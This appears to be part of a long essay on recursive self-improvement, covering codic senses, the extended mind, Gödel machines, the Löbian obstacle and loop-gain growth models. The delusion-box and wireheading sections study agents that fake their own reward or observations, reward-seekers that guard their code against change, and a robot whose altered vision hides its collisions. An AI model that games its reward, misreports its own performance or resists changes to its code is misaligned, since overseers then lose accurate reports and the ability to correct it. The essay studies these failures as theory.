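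Yudkowsky adds that Deep Blue was not a sense, because a sense on its own is helpless and Deep Blue was not. He admits that this does not follow by definition, but he thinks it is true in practice. He believes that programmers who write a system's higher layers directly as code don't make those layers genuinely flexible.

Surprisingly, the robot's vision system in case A fails this criterion if it just sends its map to a fixed steering program, because no concepts form anywhere. It then has more in common with Deep Blue's evaluation of positions than with a sense. The viewer in case B also fails, because it lays out text for the base model, which has to find any patterns itself. The viewer is more like a pair of glasses, which changes what reaches the eye.

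Whether something meets the criterion depends on its connections as well as its code. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov linking his brain to a computer and writing search trees that feed into his intuitive perception of the board. Kasparov could use the same search code as Deep Blue, but he would notice recurring patterns in the results and form concepts about them. So an agent might gain a sense by connecting an old program to itself in a new way.

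### Where the agent ends

A viewer that isn't a sense could still be part of the agent, as its memory is. To decide that, we need some account of where an agent ends. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, offered one for people. (This is the same Chalmers who later reconstructed Good's argument.)

Clark and Chalmers start from the computer game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her head, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds for a quarter turn, or press a button, which takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press it just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking. The button does the same work and seems to differ only in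 being outside her skull.

This leads to the parity principle, under which a process in the outside world is part of thinking if we would readily accept it as part of thinking were it to happen inside the head. One objection is that people can easily be separated from their tools. Clark and Chalmers reply that what matters is whether the tool is reliably there when needed. Their well-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. The notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so they argue that he believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up.

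By this standard, the viewer in case B is part of the coding agent. If the base model gathered a function and all its callers internally, we would count that as part of how the agent reads code. The viewer does the same job outside the model, and the agent uses it whenever it reads code and reads less well without it. A spreadsheet could qualify too, if an accounting agent used it for every budget. Yudkowsky would still deny that the spreadsheet was a sense, but it could be part of the agent without being one.

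The principle may count too much as part of an agent. It would make even a public testing program part of every agent that relied on it, so speeding up the program would be self-improvement for all of those agents at once. A critic could also apply the principle in reverse, arguing that if we would call something a mere tool when it is outside the head, moving it inside shouldn't turn it into thinking. The Tetris example doesn't settle which direction is right. Clark and Chalmers discuss a somewhat similar view, which treats even a person's own memory as an external resource that the real thinking draws on. They respond that this makes the mind too small. Applied to a coding agent, the view would leave little more than the base model.

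The test of reliable coupling seems more useful for artificial agents than the argument about skulls. Developers can check how often the agent reads code through the viewer and how much worse it performs without the viewer.

A discussion on LessWrong about what counts as self-modification produced another possible boundary, based on running costs. With enough paper and patience, a person can carry out the steps of any program by hand, but she has not thereby turned into the program. The proposal defines an AI's "emulation penalty" for a program P as

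penalty(P) = (time the AI's fastest emulation of P takes) ÷ (time P takes running directly on the AI's machine)

An AI that can write and run machine instructions has a penalty of 1. The person who proposed the measure guessed that the penalty would be 10 to 100 for an AI restricted to a higher-level programming language, and billions or more for one that had to work everything out on an external paper tape. The highest penalty over all programs indicates how far the AI is from being able to turn itself into any agent its hardware could run.

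This penalty matters for a codic sense. Running every line of a thousand-line program on Yudkowsky's 1,100 inputs means 1.1 million tests. A processor can do that quickly if the lines are simple, but a base model that had to write out the steps of each test could take longer than the result was worth. But the penalty doesn't work well as a boundary for the agent. A coding agent can run a chess program at full speed without gaining any chess concepts, while Otto depends on his notebook for everything even though it is slow. The penalty measures how much computation an agent needs to run a program, which doesn't show whether the rest of the agent uses the results.

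An example from the same discussion suggests that the boundary matters less for recursion. Suppose function f does nothing except call g, and g does nothing except call f. Neither calls itself, but together they form a recursive loop. Two AI systems could likewise improve each other without either one modifying itself. If the viewer in case B were a separate AI that also tuned the coding agent, someone who drew the line between them would find no self-improvement on either side, even though the gains would still feed back. To find out whether a process is recursive, we have to trace the effects of a change, including those outside the agent.

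### Designing new modules

Sotala treats a new sense as a special case of a new mental module, and he argues that an AI would want to design modules because specialised methods can exploit the regularities of a particular kind of problem. A general method has to search an unlimited space of possible solutions. Many computational problems are intractable in general but have fast solutions in special cases. A mind that could build a custom module for each task might therefore outperform biological minds in any domain, even without better hardware.

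This is why Sotala expected a disproportionate effect from improving the module that makes modules, as in case C. The size of the effect depends on factors he did not estimate. An agent that already had most of the modules it needed would gain little from a better module designer. So would an agent whose modules were quick to design but slow to test, because the designer would spend most of its time waiting for test results.

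His argument also connects cases B and C, because designing a module for a software agent largely means writing code, so a codic sense would improve the design subsystem as well. Sotala cites the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who thought software was inherently difficult partly because people cannot visualise it as they can a physical product, and any picture covers only a small part of a program. If Brooks is right, a sense for code would remove an obstacle to designing every other module.

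Sotala gives another example, in which improving one subsystem leads to a chain of further improvements. An AI improves its pattern recognition, which lets it notice inefficiencies in itself. Fixing them frees up processing time, which the AI uses to notice more. This requires the AI to apply its pattern recognition to its own workings, much as the robot in case A would have to point its camera at its own wiring diagram. The chain stops once the AI has fixed the inefficiencies it can recognise, unless the freed time leads to another improvement in pattern recognition.

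### What happened when AI systems learned to program

*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, by Soares and Bensinger, responded to critics who thought Yudkowsky had given the subject too much attention. In a 2022 reply, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said his impression was that Yudkowsky expected AI to be much better than people at programming because people lack a codic cortex and so program very badly for their level of intelligence. Christiano thought this fitted the modern world poorly, because the systems that actually write code were learning to do it with styles and tools similar to those of human programmers, "rather than any kind of new perceptual modality".

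Christiano's larger disagreement was about timing. He expected AI to reach human level in AI research at about the same time as in other work, by doing the kinds of things human engineers do, though more crudely, with many attempts and small steps. By contrast, if programming needs a special sense that people lack, an AI that acquired one might become superhuman at improving AI while still unimpressive at most other things.

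The best reply on Yudkowsky's behalf is that styles and tools are the wrong evidence. He defined the codic sense by the processing between raw code and the agent's concepts, and he said that it does not write code. A language model trained on human programs will tend to write like a human, whatever features it has learned to detect. Its base model processes all the code in its input together, which is closer to Yudkowsky's description of seeing the code at once than to a person reading line by line. Training might therefore have produced something like a codic sense that nobody designed.

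But this reply makes the idea much less important, because if a codic sense comes from the same training that teaches a model to write essays and answer questions, there is less reason to expect programming to improve much faster than other abilities. Christiano could accept that the models have such a sense and keep his view about timing. To defend the original prediction, one would have to argue that training on code produces much better perception than training on other material, perhaps because a computer can run code and check what it does.

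One commenter on LessWrong has since complained that as language models got better at writing code that works, they got worse at writing code that is clean and well organised. If that is true in general, it weakens Christiano's point about human-like style. But untidy code is not evidence of a new sense, since a system could write it because its training rewarded only passing tests.

Skill at programming does not show that a model has a codic sense either, because a model could get good results by recognising familiar text and trying many solutions. The reply therefore remains a hypothesis about what happens inside the models. Researchers could test it by giving a model two programs that compute the same function in different ways, and a third that looks almost identical to one of them but computes something else. If the model has learned the invariant, its internal activity should be more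 alike for the two equivalent programs than for the two that look alike. The researchers should then alter that activity directly and check whether the model's predictions about the program's output change to match, because a pattern can be present in a network without the network using it. The Fibonacci programs would be a poor choice for this test because they appear in so many textbooks that a model could have learned from the surrounding text that the two versions belong together.

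## Formal models of an agent that rewrites its own perception

Unlike a thought experiment, a formal model has to state how an agent decides that a new sense is better than its old one. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed an agent that may rewrite any part of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, but the design specifies exactly what an agent would have to know before changing itself, which is its main value here.

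### How a Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. The solver deals with the outside world, and it can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that carrying it out would pay off. It reasons from axioms that describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
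- the initial software, including the proof searcher itself;
- the environment, as far as the designers know it;
- the utility function, which defines what the machine should maximise (for example, expected total reward over the rest of its life) and counts the cost of every computation.

The searcher tests small programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so they cannot write an invalid step. The searcher gives shorter programs more running time and raises the total time from one phase to the next. It stops when it reaches a theorem of the form

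u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

where u is the utility function. If the machine doesn't switch, it carries on with its present software and keeps searching for other rewrites. A rewrite therefore has to beat both the old software and anything the machine might find by waiting.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post asked how an AI would judge whether a new memory algorithm was "better". Yudkowsky answered that a reasonably sophisticated AI would have something like an internal economy, with expected utility as its currency, and would know what each component's work was worth to the others. A Gödel machine values its parts in this way. If the robot in case A were a Gödel machine, it would value sharper vision only for the reward it brought, including any reward gained by freeing computing time for later redesigns.

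### What the robot would have to prove

The robot's vision belongs to the solver, and a rewrite of the solver alone is among the simplest self-improvements that Schmidhuber lists. Even so, the robot would have to prove quite a lot:

1. what the new vision code computes from any given image, and how long it takes;
2. how images relate to real shelves and people, in all the conditions the robot expects to meet;
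3. that the steering program will hit fewer shelves with the new maps (a more accurate map may not be enough, because the steering may depend on quirks of the old one);
4. that the avoided collisions are worth the time the installation takes;
5. that installing the new vision now is better than continuing to search with the old one.

The second item is probably the hardest. A Gödel machine can turn the current contents of its memory into a theorem without further proof, which is how the recorded footage could enter its reasoning. But the theorem only establishes that the memory holds certain bits. To conclude that there is a shelf two metres ahead, the robot needs an axiom that links such bits to shelves. If the designers wrote that axiom for a warehouse at noon, the robot could crash at dusk even after proving that its new vision was better.

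The last item depends on whether the proof searcher survives the rewrite. Suppose the robot has 10,000 working hours left and hits three shelves an hour. It has found a vision system that would reduce this to two, and it expects to need another 100 hours of searching to find one that reduces it to one. If the robot installs the first system now and keeps searching, it will hit 10,100 shelves in all. If it waits for the better system, it will hit 10,200, so it should install the first one now. But if the first system takes up so much memory that the robot must delete its proof searcher to install it, the robot should wait, because otherwise it will never find the better system and will hit 20,000 shelves.

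Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to often be easier to justify than total ones. In his example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8:00 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. The agent only needs to prove that leaving now is better than staying, and it can plan the details of the route later. Changing one subsystem has a similar advantage over redesigning the whole agent.

In case C, the closest equivalent is a rewrite of the proof searcher. Some proofs that such a rewrite is worthwhile may also be short. For example, if the machine can double the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines in negligible time, it can prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating either utility. Proving that a searcher with a quite different strategy is better would be harder.

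### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any utility function that can be formalised, provided that the axioms are consistent. It states that whenever a Gödel machine carries out a rewrite it has proved useful, starting that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. This follows almost directly from what the machine has to prove, which is that rewriting now is better than waiting, where waiting already includes every rewrite it might find later.

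Schmidhuber also concludes that the machine doesn't need a separate program to improve its improver, and another to improve that one. Utility covers the rest of the machine's life, so a proof that a rewrite is useful already includes that rewrite's effects on all later ones.

Being "globally optimal" doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore good rewrites that it can't prove to be good. Other rewrites can be proved good, but the proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber's searcher is optimal only up to a constant factor, which can be enormous. If the right proof-writing program is 20 instructions long and there are 50 instructions to choose from, the bound on this factor is 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴. The machine may be able to reduce the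 factor by rewriting its searcher, but it must first find a proof that this is worthwhile.

The theorem doesn't imply that self-improvement continues, either. If the best possible policy is to press a lever forever as fast as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time, which would be an optimal self-improvement but also its last.

Schmidhuber's reply to worries about unprovable improvements is that people can't do much about them either. This seems too quick, because engineers usually test a new vision system and accept some risk instead of proving that it is better. Schmidhuber's earlier learning programs did something similar by undoing changes to themselves that had not led to faster reward. Some recent coding agents named after the Gödel machine also rely on tests instead of proofs.

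### Which parts the machine may change

Yudkowsky accepted in 2008 that the Gödel machine was a genuine case of recursion, but thought the problem was harder than Schmidhuber seemed to think. He added that some of Schmidhuber's suggestions might hamper the system with a protected level that it cannot change. He didn't say which suggestions.

Schmidhuber holds that the machine has no unmodifiable software. It can rewrite its solver, its proof searcher and its axioms. It can also rewrite its utility function and the test that rewrites must pass, as long as it proves that the new versions are better according to the old ones. The rewriting program can't change only some parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. So Yudkowsky's objection fails if he meant code that the machine can't edit. It is stronger as an objection to the original test. The first rewrite has to pass that test, so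 the original axioms could keep the machine from ever adopting better ones.

It might be useful to protect part of an agent's perception from its own rewrites. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the machine earns reward whenever two particular bits in its memory are both 1, and he assumes that only input from outside can change them. The solver therefore can't write itself a reward, though it might still be able to arrange for the right bits to arrive from outside.

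### Judging a new sense by means of that sense

An agent that changes its vision sees the results through the part it has just changed, whereas an agent that changes only its planning sees them as it did before. Suppose a robot counts its collisions by camera. With its old vision, it hits five shelves a day and sees all five collisions. Its new vision can't recognise grey steel shelving, so it now hits eight shelves a day and sees only three of the collisions. The robot therefore measures an improvement even though it is hitting more shelves.

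The robot could use its old vision to test the new one, but this leads to the opposite mistake. If the old system labelled the test footage and missed every glass door, a new system that detects glass doors will be marked wrong for each one it finds. The robot needs evidence that doesn't pass through either system, such as a switch in its bumper or a person who checks it for dents. A bumper switch is also a sense, but it is unlikely to fail on the same shelves as the camera.

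Standard models of rational choice don't face this problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that these models treat an agent as cleanly separated from its environment, so it never has to reason about its own internal parts. A Gödel machine does reason about its parts, and it uses its old axioms and utility function to evaluate a new vision system before installing it. The new system's output, however favourable, therefore can't influence the decision to install it. After installation, however, the machine's later proofs will depend on that output.

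### The delusion box

The robot with poor eyesight for grey shelving made an honest mistake. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider agents that can deceive themselves on purpose. They imagine a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's inputs. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program for the box:

observation = d(signal from the world)

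Here d is the agent's program. It initially passes every signal through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program. If the robot's utility depends on what its vision system reports, redesigning the vision system amounts to choosing d.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents based on AIXI, an idealised learner that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience but is not itself computable. They present most of their results as informal arguments, not theorems.

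The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show it the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Suppose it believes with probability P that it has such a box, and that it would get an average reward of r without using it. Using the box is worth at least P and not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), so using it is better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

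The goal-seeking agent gains utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. If reaching the goal takes ten steps but the box can fake those observations in one, the agent will choose the box even if it thinks the chance that the box exists is only slightly above 1 in 512.

The prediction-seeking agent gains utility when it predicts its next observation correctly, so it sets the box to show it something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a lasting reason to leave the box alone. It gains utility by ruling out possible environments, and it can't learn anything more about the outside world from observations it has programmed itself.

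These agents also lose different amounts of information about the world when they deceive themselves. The reward-seeking agent can falsify its reward and leave its other observations intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations of the world, so they no longer perceive it.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which puts a self-deceiving agent at risk. They argue that, in a simplified case, the ideal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. The goal-seeking agent might find a safe place before it uses the box, or it might pursue its goal without the box. The prediction-seeking agent has to observe the world to notice threats, but doing so leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but it continues to explore.

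They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It would be a poor choice for controlling a warehouse robot, however, because an agent that seeks only knowledge has no reason of its own to avoid shelves and might drive into one to find out what happens.

Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would not prevent the agent from using the delusion box, even though the machine must prove that a change is useful before making it. Schmidhuber says that a Gödel machine can't adopt a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards, because it would evaluate the new function using the present one. But the delusion box changes only the inputs to the present function. If utility is simply the reward received, the machine can correctly prove that the box will increase it.

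One proposed remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. Bill Hibbard defends this idea in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. ("Wireheading" means stimulating one's own reward centre directly.) Hibbard argues that people care about facts in the world, such as their health and relationships, and that a pleasant signal in the brain does not replace them. A robot with this kind of utility function would use its current model to predict the effects of installing vision that hid collisions. It would predict more damaged shelves and reject the change.

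The model has to be accurate, though. Hibbard answers that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler problems than wireheading, just as he might shoot himself if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. That is true, but the robot builds its model from what it sees. If it installs faulty vision by mistake, its model will gradually come to agree with that vision, and it may never notice the error. Hibbard's remedy removes the motive for self-deception, but the robot still needs its bumper switch to detect this kind of mistake.

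Yampolskiy reviewed proposals of this kind in the 2013 paper *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*. He concluded that wireheading was still unsolved for rational self-improving systems above a certain level of capability, although many people expected such systems to avoid it.

### Trusting a successor that reasons equally well

An agent that perceives the world correctly and wants the right things may still be unable to prove that its future self is trustworthy. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which can approve similar ones in turn, like a pattern of tiles. They found a difficulty, which they called the Löbian obstacle, that can arise when an agent and its planned successor both reason in the same formal system, T, and act only when they can prove that an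 action is safe.

1. Before it builds the successor, the agent has to prove in T that the successor's actions will be safe.
2. It can't check each action in advance, because the successor will face situations that the agent can't foresee.
3. It does know that the successor will act only on a proof in T that the action is safe.
4. So it needs a general rule that lets it infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe".
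5. T can't provide this rule if T is consistent. According to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when it can already prove S itself.

Such a rule would let T prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't do. Let S be the statement 0 = 1, and suppose T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T also proves that 0 is not 1, it could prove that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent.

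The agent could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, because a stronger system can sometimes prove a weaker one sound. But this is a poor way to self-improve, since repeating it would make each generation a weaker reasoner than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described technical ways around the obstacle but considered them only partial solutions.

This obstacle also affects Schmidhuber's conclusion about recursion. A proof that a rewrite is useful has to account for all later rewrites, which the machine will accept on the basis of proofs it hasn't found yet. The optimality theorem holds if the machine can prove that a rewrite is useful, but the Löbian obstacle is a reason to doubt that it can do so when the rewrite has complicated consequences.

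Letting agents trust their successors more freely can cause the opposite problem. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes a procrastination paradox, in which faulty reasoning allows an agent to put off an important task forever. For example, an agent that has to press a button at some point might do nothing today because it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way. Rules strict enough to prevent this may leave the agent unable to justify even obviously safe rewrites.

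Real machines don't automatically escape the obstacle, even though Löb's theorem assumes unlimited time and memory for proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proved a version for reasoners with limited resources. One critic objected that people seem able to predict their own behaviour despite Löb's theorem. This is a fair point about minds that don't rely on formal proof, and some later work has moved away from relying on it.

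*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Its simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They don't find this result very satisfying, because such an agent never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict. They also study an agent that chooses one action at a time, but for that agent they have to assume that its separate choices don't work against each other.

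To apply their result to case A, suppose that the robot's observations are raw camera images and that it has already chosen the best response to every possible image. Better vision software would then be of no use to it. A real robot benefits from new vision software because it can't compute the best response to every image. So the result helps explain why an ideal agent might keep its properties over time, but not what a limited agent gains by redesigning its senses.

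### When only the vision changes

The Löbian obstacle doesn't depend on how much of itself the agent changes. Even if the agent changes nothing, including its reasoner, its future self will act on proofs in T, and the agent can't prove in general that those proofs will be sound.

It helps more that the robot in case A steers with an ordinary program that doesn't prove anything while the robot drives. The robot can analyse how this program behaves with the old vision and the new one. It doesn't need a general rule about trusting proofs in T.

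The robot may need such a rule again if it plans to keep redesigning itself. The new vision will give the same reasoner different observations, which may lead it to accept different rewrites. However, the robot only has to show that the new vision is better than the old one, and both would use the same reasoner. If the robot could show that its later rewrites would be the same either way, it could leave them out of the comparison. Otherwise, it would need some limit on the harm they could do.

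The obstacle is therefore probably milder in case A than in case C, at least if the agent in case C gives its design subsystem new axioms or rules of inference. If the new subsystem only looks for the same proofs in a different order, the difference is much smaller.

Sound reasoning doesn't protect the robot from false observations, though. If its new vision fails to detect grey shelving, the robot can reason correctly in T and still conclude that a blocked aisle is clear. It could detect this mistake with its bumper switch, but not by proving that T is sound.

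## Growth models of how a local gain feeds further gains

Before changing its vision, a Gödel machine would have to prove that the change would be beneficial overall, counting all the later consequences. People who build growth models instead estimate how much further improvement each improvement brings about on average, and whether the gains get larger or smaller from one round to the next.

In 2002, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a row of dominoes. He wanted to know how much an improvement achieves together with all the further improvements it sets off. One domino might fall alone, knock over a few others or bring down the whole row, depending on how they are arranged. In an AI, the length of the chain depends on how far self-encapsulation has gone, meaning how many of its own parts the AI has already reworked. Yudkowsky expected an immature AI to begin with small parts for which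 its programmers could supply a simple measure of performance, so early improvements would trigger few others.

### A loop with assumed numbers

A small model shows why it matters how many parts an agent can change. Its numbers are all assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates for any real system.

Suppose that a 1% gain in subsystem i raises the agent's design ability by eᵢ percent, and that a 1% gain in design ability lets the agent raise subsystem i by rᵢ percent in the next round. A gain in design ability then passes through the subsystem and back, and each trip multiplies it by eᵢ × rᵢ. The loop gain, k, adds up these products for all the parts that the agent can change:

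k = e₁r₁ + e₂r₂ + e₃r₃ + ...

An initial gain of 1% in design ability brings another k percent in the next round, k² percent in the round after that, and so on. As long as k stays constant and below 1, the total comes to

1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1/(1 − k)

times the initial gain. (This adds the percentages instead of compounding them, which is accurate enough when the gains are small.)

| Subsystem | e | r | k if the agent can change only this part | Multiplier |
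|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision (case A) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 1.03 |
| Code viewer (case B) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.18 |
| Design subsystem (case C) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 |

A 1% improvement in the robot's vision raises its design ability by 0.05%, perhaps because the new vision leaves more computing time for design work. Feedback adds only about a thousandth of a percentage point to that. A 1% improvement in the design subsystem raises design ability by 0.8% directly and by 4% after feedback. This final effect is nearly 80 times that of vision, but feedback explains only a factor of five, and the rest comes from the direct effect, which is 16 times as large.

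If a single agent has all three subsystems but can change only the viewer and the design subsystem, k is 0.95 and the multiplier is 20. If it can also change its vision, k rises to 0.975 and the multiplier to 40. Vision contributes almost nothing to the loop by itself, but here it doubles the total because gains now shrink slightly more slowly from one round to the next. Self-encapsulation could therefore have little effect at first and a large effect later.

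That result depends on the agent working on all three parts as hard as it would work on one. If it has to divide a fixed amount of effort equally among them, each r might fall to a third of its value. Then k would be 0.325 and the multiplier only 1.5, so the agent would do better to leave its vision alone and concentrate on the design subsystem. The result is also very sensitive to small changes in e. Raising e for the design subsystem from 0.8 to 0.83 would put k slightly above 1, where the formula no longer applies. Nobody can measure such quantities precisely enough to predict the total when k is close to 1.

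When the loop gain k is exactly 1, every round brings the same percentage gain as the last, and when k is above 1 the gains grow. Neither pattern can continue if k falls as the agent uses up the easy improvements. Suppose k starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.2 each round. An initial gain of 1% leads to gains of 1.2%, 1.2%, 0.96%, 0.58% and so on, and by the seventh round the gains have stopped. The total is 5.2%, only slightly more than a constant k of 0.8 would produce. Knowing that k starts above 1 is therefore of little use unless we also know how quickly it declines.

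The smooth percentages also leave out what Yudkowsky called the ladder question, which is whether climbing one rung lets the AI see enough new opportunities to reach the next. Nine small improvements to a viewer might have no effect on design ability, and a tenth might let the agent follow a function across the whole program for the first time, so an average value of e would be wrong for all ten.

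Percentages of "design ability" depend on the scale used, so one might object that they mean nothing without an agreed scale. Chalmers concedes that if his argument for an explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithm. The loop gain is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If we squared every score, a 1% gain would become a gain of about 2%, which would double e, halve r and leave k unchanged. The scale still affects how impressive the final total looks.

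### When the other parts don't speed up

The values of e have an upper limit when a subsystem helps only by saving time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives that limit. If a part takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose the coding agent in case B spends 10% of its working time reading code. Even a viewer that eliminated all of that time would make the agent only about 1.11 times as fast (1/0.9). If reading took 60% of the time, the same viewer would make it 2.5 times as fast.

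The law covers only time. In an earlier example, the new viewer raised the share of the agent's edits that pass its tests from one in twenty to one in ten. The agent then needs half as many attempts, and each attempt it avoids saves writing and testing time as well as reading time. If the viewer also removed the reading time, accepted changes would arrive 2.2 times as fast. An estimate based only on the 10% of time spent reading would be much too low.

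Once one part has improved, however, the other parts account for more of the total. If tests took 60% of the agent's time before the reading delay disappeared, they take 67% afterwards. Improving the viewer again would save no time, so its e for speed has fallen to zero.

An agent's total improvement depends on how its gains combine as well as on how large each one is. If an agent has ten parts that run one after another, and each can become at most twice as fast, then doubling the speed of all ten only doubles the speed of the agent. But some gains multiply. A program that needs half as many operations, on a chip that performs twice as many per second, finishes in a quarter of the time. Ten independent doublings of that kind would give a factor of 1,024. An agent can therefore improve enormously even if returns run out quickly in every part, provided it can keep finding new parts whose gains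 multiply with the old ones.

### How long a round takes

The multiplier gives the size of the total gain but not its speed. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the difference with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes.

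About 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late because they came from the decay of short-lived fission products, not from the fission itself. With the prompt neutrons alone, k was 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. The late neutrons raised k above 1, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. If prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second.

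Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent, but the arithmetic of a chain reaction applies to any process with a fast loop and a slow one. A coding agent might edit scaffolding such as its viewer and memory in minutes, while its developers need months to train a new base model, and new chips take longer still. If the quick edits have a loop gain of 0.6 and the slower loops raise the total to 1.1, improvement would sustain itself, but only at the pace of model training and chip production. Scaffolding edits could drive rapid improvement only if their own loop gain reached 1.

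Each round of improvement might also take less time than the last. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", in which AI systems that design computer chips run on the chips they design. If each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own time, the first takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. These intervals add up to four years, so speed would double infinitely many times within four years. Chalmers acknowledges that physics rules this out. Amdahl's law suggests a more immediate limit, because the designers would think faster but manufacturing the chips would still take as long as before.

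### Whether the returns hold up

The most disputed quantity is how k changes as an AI improves. Yudkowsky distinguishes three views.

The first possibility is that self-improvement slows almost to a halt. Many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so an AI that invests w units of work in itself gets a return of log(w). If w is 1,000, the return in base 10 is 3. Reinvesting it raises the return to 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann could do much less interesting work than he did, because the easy discoveries had already been made. Millions of copies would accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

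On the second view, k is only slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades while people reinvested their discoveries. A single AI would contribute very little to progress in AI compared with billions of people and all their tools. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Change would still be rapid, since Hanson had predicted that the world economy might come to double in between a month and a year. If an AI gets better mostly through thousands of improvements made elsewhere, a redesign of one of its own parts can have only a small e.

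Yudkowsky defends a third view, that an AI able to reinvest its gains quickly would improve explosively. His case rests partly on the contrast he drew in 2008 between inventing agriculture and rewriting one's own source code. He also argues from evolution that advances in intelligence do not become exponentially harder, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

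The evolutionary evidence counts somewhat against the fizzle, at least for designs as far from any physical limit as an early human brain. But whole brains changed in many respects at once, so the evidence doesn't show whether better vision alone would have helped a creature. Natural selection also did not improve as brains did, so the record can show that returns stayed reasonably high, but not that gains improved the process that produced them.

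Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he expects returns to hold up better than his halving example suggests. He thinks a 10% gain in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that made the next gain much larger than 10%. He notes that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. This comparison seems to support his view only weakly. It shows that small differences in ability can produce large differences in what people design, but the feedback also requires the thing designed to be a better designer of computers than its maker, and Turing's computer was not.

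Chalmers also argues that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because parents can't produce more intelligent children by getting better at it. Copying a brain isn't either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Learning algorithms and ordinary programs do seem extendible. The distinction also applies to parts of an agent. The robot's vision stops improving if its design method is to copy a human-made vision system more faithfully, but it may keep improving if the method is to train on more varied footage.

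An agent that changes one part at a time may also get stuck on a design that any one change would make worse, even though a better design exists. Chalmers thinks this is less likely in a design space with many dimensions, and adds that a designer can leap to a promising design some distance away. Yudkowsky made a similar point about evolution, which can't plan several new components together as an engineer can. If five genes for parts of an eye each occurred independently in 20% of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. An agent that tests each edit separately has the same limitation. It might reject a new viewer because its memory can't store the viewer's output, and reject a new memory format because the old viewer wouldn't use it, even though the two changes together might be its best available improvement.

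### Whether there is a ceiling

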